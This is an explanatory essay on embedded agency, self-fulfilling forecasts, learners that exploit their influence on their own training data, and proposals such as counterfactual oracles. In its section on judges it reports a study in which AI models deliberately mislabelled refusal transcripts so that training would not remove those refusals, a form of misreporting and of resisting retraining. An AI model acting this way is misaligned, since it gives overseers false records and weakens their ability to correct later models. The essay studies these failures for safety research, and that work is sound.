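Traditional theories of rational action avoid the dilemma by placing the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and observes it only on the screen. He can hold all of it in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her choices are among the facts about it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded".

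The best-known theory of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI is not computable, so none of those environments contains it. Emmy can't reason this way because no complete model of her world fits inside her head. Her hypotheses therefore leave out the true one, like those of a misspecified learner. She may also meet copies of herself, or people who have already predicted what she will do.

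Emmy's self-knowledge causes another problem. Suppose she can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and is certain that she will take the five. To value the ten, she would have to average over cases with probability zero, which means dividing by zero. An agent that searches for proofs about its actions can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant show that it can prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and therefore take the five. The statement is true because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic any "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. This agent can make the mistake without the bad luck that led to the closed kiosk's false belief, and further thought doesn't help it.

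A little uncertainty about one's own actions does not fix this. In another of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, but only because of the damage, which is a confounder. Exploration removes the confounder, so over many similar choices the agent can learn what the right path is like.

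### Forecasts that make themselves true

An embedded forecaster can face several forecasts that would all come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, so the actual probability becomes

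$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

A *fixed point* is a forecast that is correct once people have read it, so that $f(p) = p$. The table shows the three fixed points and the two most extreme forecasts.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

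The forecast the newspaper gets depends on how it trains the AI. Suppose it repeatedly replaces the forecast with the frequency of runs that followed the previous forecast. Starting from 50 per cent, the forecast moves to 47.6 and eventually to 10. Starting from 70, it moves to 71.8 and eventually to 90. The fixed point at 60 is unstable because the slightest deviation from it grows. The procedure therefore ends at a self-fulfilling forecast of 10 per cent if it starts below 60, and 90 per cent if it starts above.

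If the newspaper instead tried out many forecasters and kept the one with the lowest error, it would choose one that predicts a run with certainty. That forecast is slightly wrong, and it makes a run nearly certain when a forecast of 10 per cent would have made one unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is an extreme one. For forecasts with two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired, but it still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy.

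*Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, argued that ordinary training would also favour the forecasts that are easiest to get right. In its example, Alice and Bob are colleagues who distrust each other, and Bob consults a predictor. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The essay claimed that a powerful predictor would forecast whichever outcome was simpler to predict.

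The essay's author later decided that this was wrong. Suppose the predictor gives the quarrel a probability of 70 per cent and the reconciliation 30. If its output is drawn at random from those probabilities, the quarrel happens 70 per cent of the time, as predicted. Training improves the predictor's account of both stories but does not push it to make the easier one more likely. The author still expects simpler stories to end up more likely because of the way such models learn.

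In Demski's parable of the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional machine that predicts whatever people ask it about, the characters disagree about how the machine will behave when its predictions affect what happens. An intern worries that it will have to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician replies that training only makes its outputs more like past observations, so it may never settle on such a prophecy. For example, a forecast that a beach will be crowded keeps people away, and the next forecast brings them back. An economist compares the machine's parts to traders in a prediction market, who profit from events that the others failed to foresee and so might gain from causing surprises. Demski doesn't confidently endorse any of these views.

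John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, argues that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. To find one deliberately, it would have to predict its own prediction, which would mean simulating itself simulating itself, and so on. This is only partly reassuring, because neither way of training the newspaper's AI requires it to know that anyone reads the forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests testing a model directly by telling it that people will try to do whatever it predicts, asking which experiment they will run next, and seeing whether it favours simple ones.

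### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners exploit their influence over their own future data. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner would perform better by exploiting it but behaves as if it did not exist.

In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected squared error at any single step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error at the current step and removes 1 from it at the next.

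In the second test, the program plays a game against its past self. It can cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Last action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step, but a program that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers instructed the programs to maximise only the current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

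Programs trained with ordinary gradient methods behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often gave worse predictions to get easier data, and cooperated with their future selves, even though their reward function had not changed. Like the newspaper that keeps its best forecaster, population-based training compares whole learners by their results, which include the effects of earlier actions.

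One of the failures involved no such competition. A program that kept a running estimate of the current reward for each action, and took a random action 10 per cent of the time, cooperated in 80 to 90 per cent of steps in three of five runs. It had no access to its previous action. Suppose it cooperated in 95 per cent of steps for half of its time and defected in 95 per cent of steps for the other half. Most of the steps in which it cooperated would then follow cooperation, and most of those in which it defected would follow defection. The average reward would be −0.095 for cooperating and −0.405 for defecting, so cooperating would look better, although it always lowers the current reward by 0.5.

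Like the kiosk's learner, this program mistakenly credits its present action with an effect of its previous one. As a result, it behaves as if it were investing in its own future. So keeping a learner ignorant of its influence does not reliably stop it from acting on that influence.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that recommends articles. Readers became more interested in topics they were shown, and they used the service more when the top article suited them better. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests more and drove away some types of reader faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type remained. When the recommender's accuracy was below 60 per cent, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so only fairly capable recommenders exploited the incentive.

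### Proposals for an indifferent learner

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to move each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that when one learner cooperates, the next one gets the benefit. This brought both kinds of undesirable behaviour close to the level of ordinary training. With small populations and frequent replacement, however, programs still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

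Swapping can also correct some false explanations. It worked for the program that credited cooperation with the wrong reward, because another learner's last action need not resemble the program's present one. But it would not help at the kiosk, where the shutters have an immediate effect. Even if 400 learners exchanged kiosks every night, a learner that always closed in the evening would still count a customer one evening in five.

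Another proposal is to score a forecast only if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a *counterfactual oracle*. After the system answers, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and calculates the reward

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the outcome and $S$ is a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The system earns nothing from answers that people read, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the same point as a diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the reward.

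Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For example, the network forecasts 6 for a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, but the company earns 7.8 if people read that forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would be self-fulfilling, because the company would earn 10.5 if people read it.

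This proposal does produce evidence against some false explanations, because hiding answers at random is a form of exploration. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital hid 5 per cent of its predictions at random and treated those patients as it used to. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent of those whose predictions were hidden would survive for six months, compared with 20 per cent of those whose predictions doctors read. The hospital would still have to compare the two groups to learn that the treatment works. If it only read the correct forecast of 40 per cent and applied its old threshold, it would go on withholding the treatment.

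The method is slow if answers are rarely hidden, and it works only for questions whose outcomes an automatic process can check. It also requires that people not ask a second system the same question when the first system's answer is hidden, because the first system might then predict a world that the second has influenced.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which answers go unread only in the system's internal model. It also notes that self-negating forecasts are desirable when people ask about risks, since a warning is meant to prevent what it predicts. The design wastes no real answers, but it also removes the random experiment. If the hospital's model already predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours die whatever doctors do, it would predict 20 per cent survival in the imagined case too.

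*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes *consequence-invariant* training, which lets the learner know about its influence but never rewards it for using that influence. The proposed system, the Scientist AI, learns only to explain a fixed dataset. It may forecast the effects of its own answers, but the results of publishing those answers never feed back into its training. The dataset also records most text as something a person claimed, to discourage the system from adopting the goals people express in it.

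An earlier paper on the same project, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), concedes that even a pure predictor could in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. In the 2026 design, separate code decides which answers to release, using criteria that people can audit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent trying to install a software patch. The predictor estimates what would happen, and the code allows the installation only if the estimated risks are below fixed thresholds.

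An honest predictor of this kind would handle some ambiguous records well. Given the log of a kiosk that always opens in the morning and closes in the evening, it should remain unsure whether opening or the time of day matters, provided it considers both. It can't run experiments during training to resolve such doubts, so someone else has to collect the data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its beliefs can still be mistaken if its hypotheses don't include the true one or it has too little data. They prove, under certain assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. An important part of the system converts raw text into labelled evidence, and they specify what this part must achieve but don't give a finished method for it.

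### A judge that knows what its labels are for

Some language models already change their judgements because of the effects those judgements will have. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic, asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction. The instructions involved either the surveillance of citizens or experiments designed to distress AI systems. The labelling models only had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

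In the standard version, the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts as negative examples when training later versions of a model. The correct label would therefore help train away the refusals. A reversed version attached this consequence to the label "compliant", and a third left it out. The table shows how often two of the judges gave the wrong label, out of 90 attempts in each condition.

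| Version of the task | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label trains refusals away | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Wrong label trains refusals away | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Standard consequence, stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard consequence, option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned no consequence. That prompt still described the judge as part of a training pipeline, but the mistakes that Lynch and colleagues inspected mostly came from loose readings of "compliant". The difference between the first two rows is better evidence, because the transcripts and the right answer were the same in both. In some of its reasoning, Mythos Preview wrote that the literal answer was "non-compliant", discussed the effect on training, and then answered "compliant".

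The stricter definition led Mythos Preview to give no usable label in 75.6 per cent of attempts, mostly because it refused to choose. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2 per cent of the time. Lynch and colleagues consider an open refusal acceptable. Judges still gave some wrong labels when they could decline, which is more worrying because they had a permitted way to object.

Models from other companies gave the wrong label in 1.1 to 14.4 per cent of attempts in the standard version. This doesn't show that they are more reliable, because the researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about. In a smaller test, models fully audited another model and then labelled it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten standard runs, and no model did so in the 30 reversed runs.

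These judges learned of their influence from one sentence in the prompt, not by experiment. The test did not reward them for wrong labels, so their preference for keeping the refusals must have come from earlier training. If developers used the labels, the judge would affect the data that later models learn from. It could also give the developers a false belief, because anyone who counted Mythos Preview's labels would conclude that the models had usually obeyed, when they had refused every time.

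### Whether agents should model themselves

The case for self-modelling is strongest where agents interact with other learners. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning improves a policy using past data, as if the environment stayed the same. Other learners change in response to the agent and try to predict it. To predict them well, the agent has to predict how they model it. The agents proposed in the paper therefore predict their own actions along with everything else.

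Such an agent can use its own choice as evidence. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate, and both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its action purely as an intervention takes the other's choice as given and defects, while one that knows the other is a copy expects both to choose the same way, so it cooperates.

Whether an action is evidence depends on what produced it, so this does not contradict the remedy for self-delusion, which was to stop treating one's own actions as evidence. A model that opens a box at random learns nothing from its choice about where the prize is, because nothing that led to the choice also placed the prize. The copies run the same program, so their choices have a common cause. Philosophers still disagree about whether cooperation is rational here, since changing one copy's choice would not cause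 the other's to change.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions converge to the truth if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, with the agents themselves in it. They construct idealised agents that meet this condition. Emmy and the kiosk's learner don't meet it, so modelling themselves may reduce their false explanations without eliminating them.

Researchers who would limit self-modelling worry mainly about what an agent would do with knowledge of its own influence. Oesterheld and colleagues write that an ideal forecaster would not think about how to influence the world. That may be impossible for a general-purpose agent, because it must have approximate knowledge of what its actions do to achieve many multi-step goals. Bengio and colleagues accept such knowledge in their predictor but try to remove any stake in the outcome. Their approach is hard to apply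 to agents that learn by acting, because reinforcement learning rewards the consequences of actions. They would instead build an agent by combining such a predictor with separate code that proposes and checks the agent's actions.
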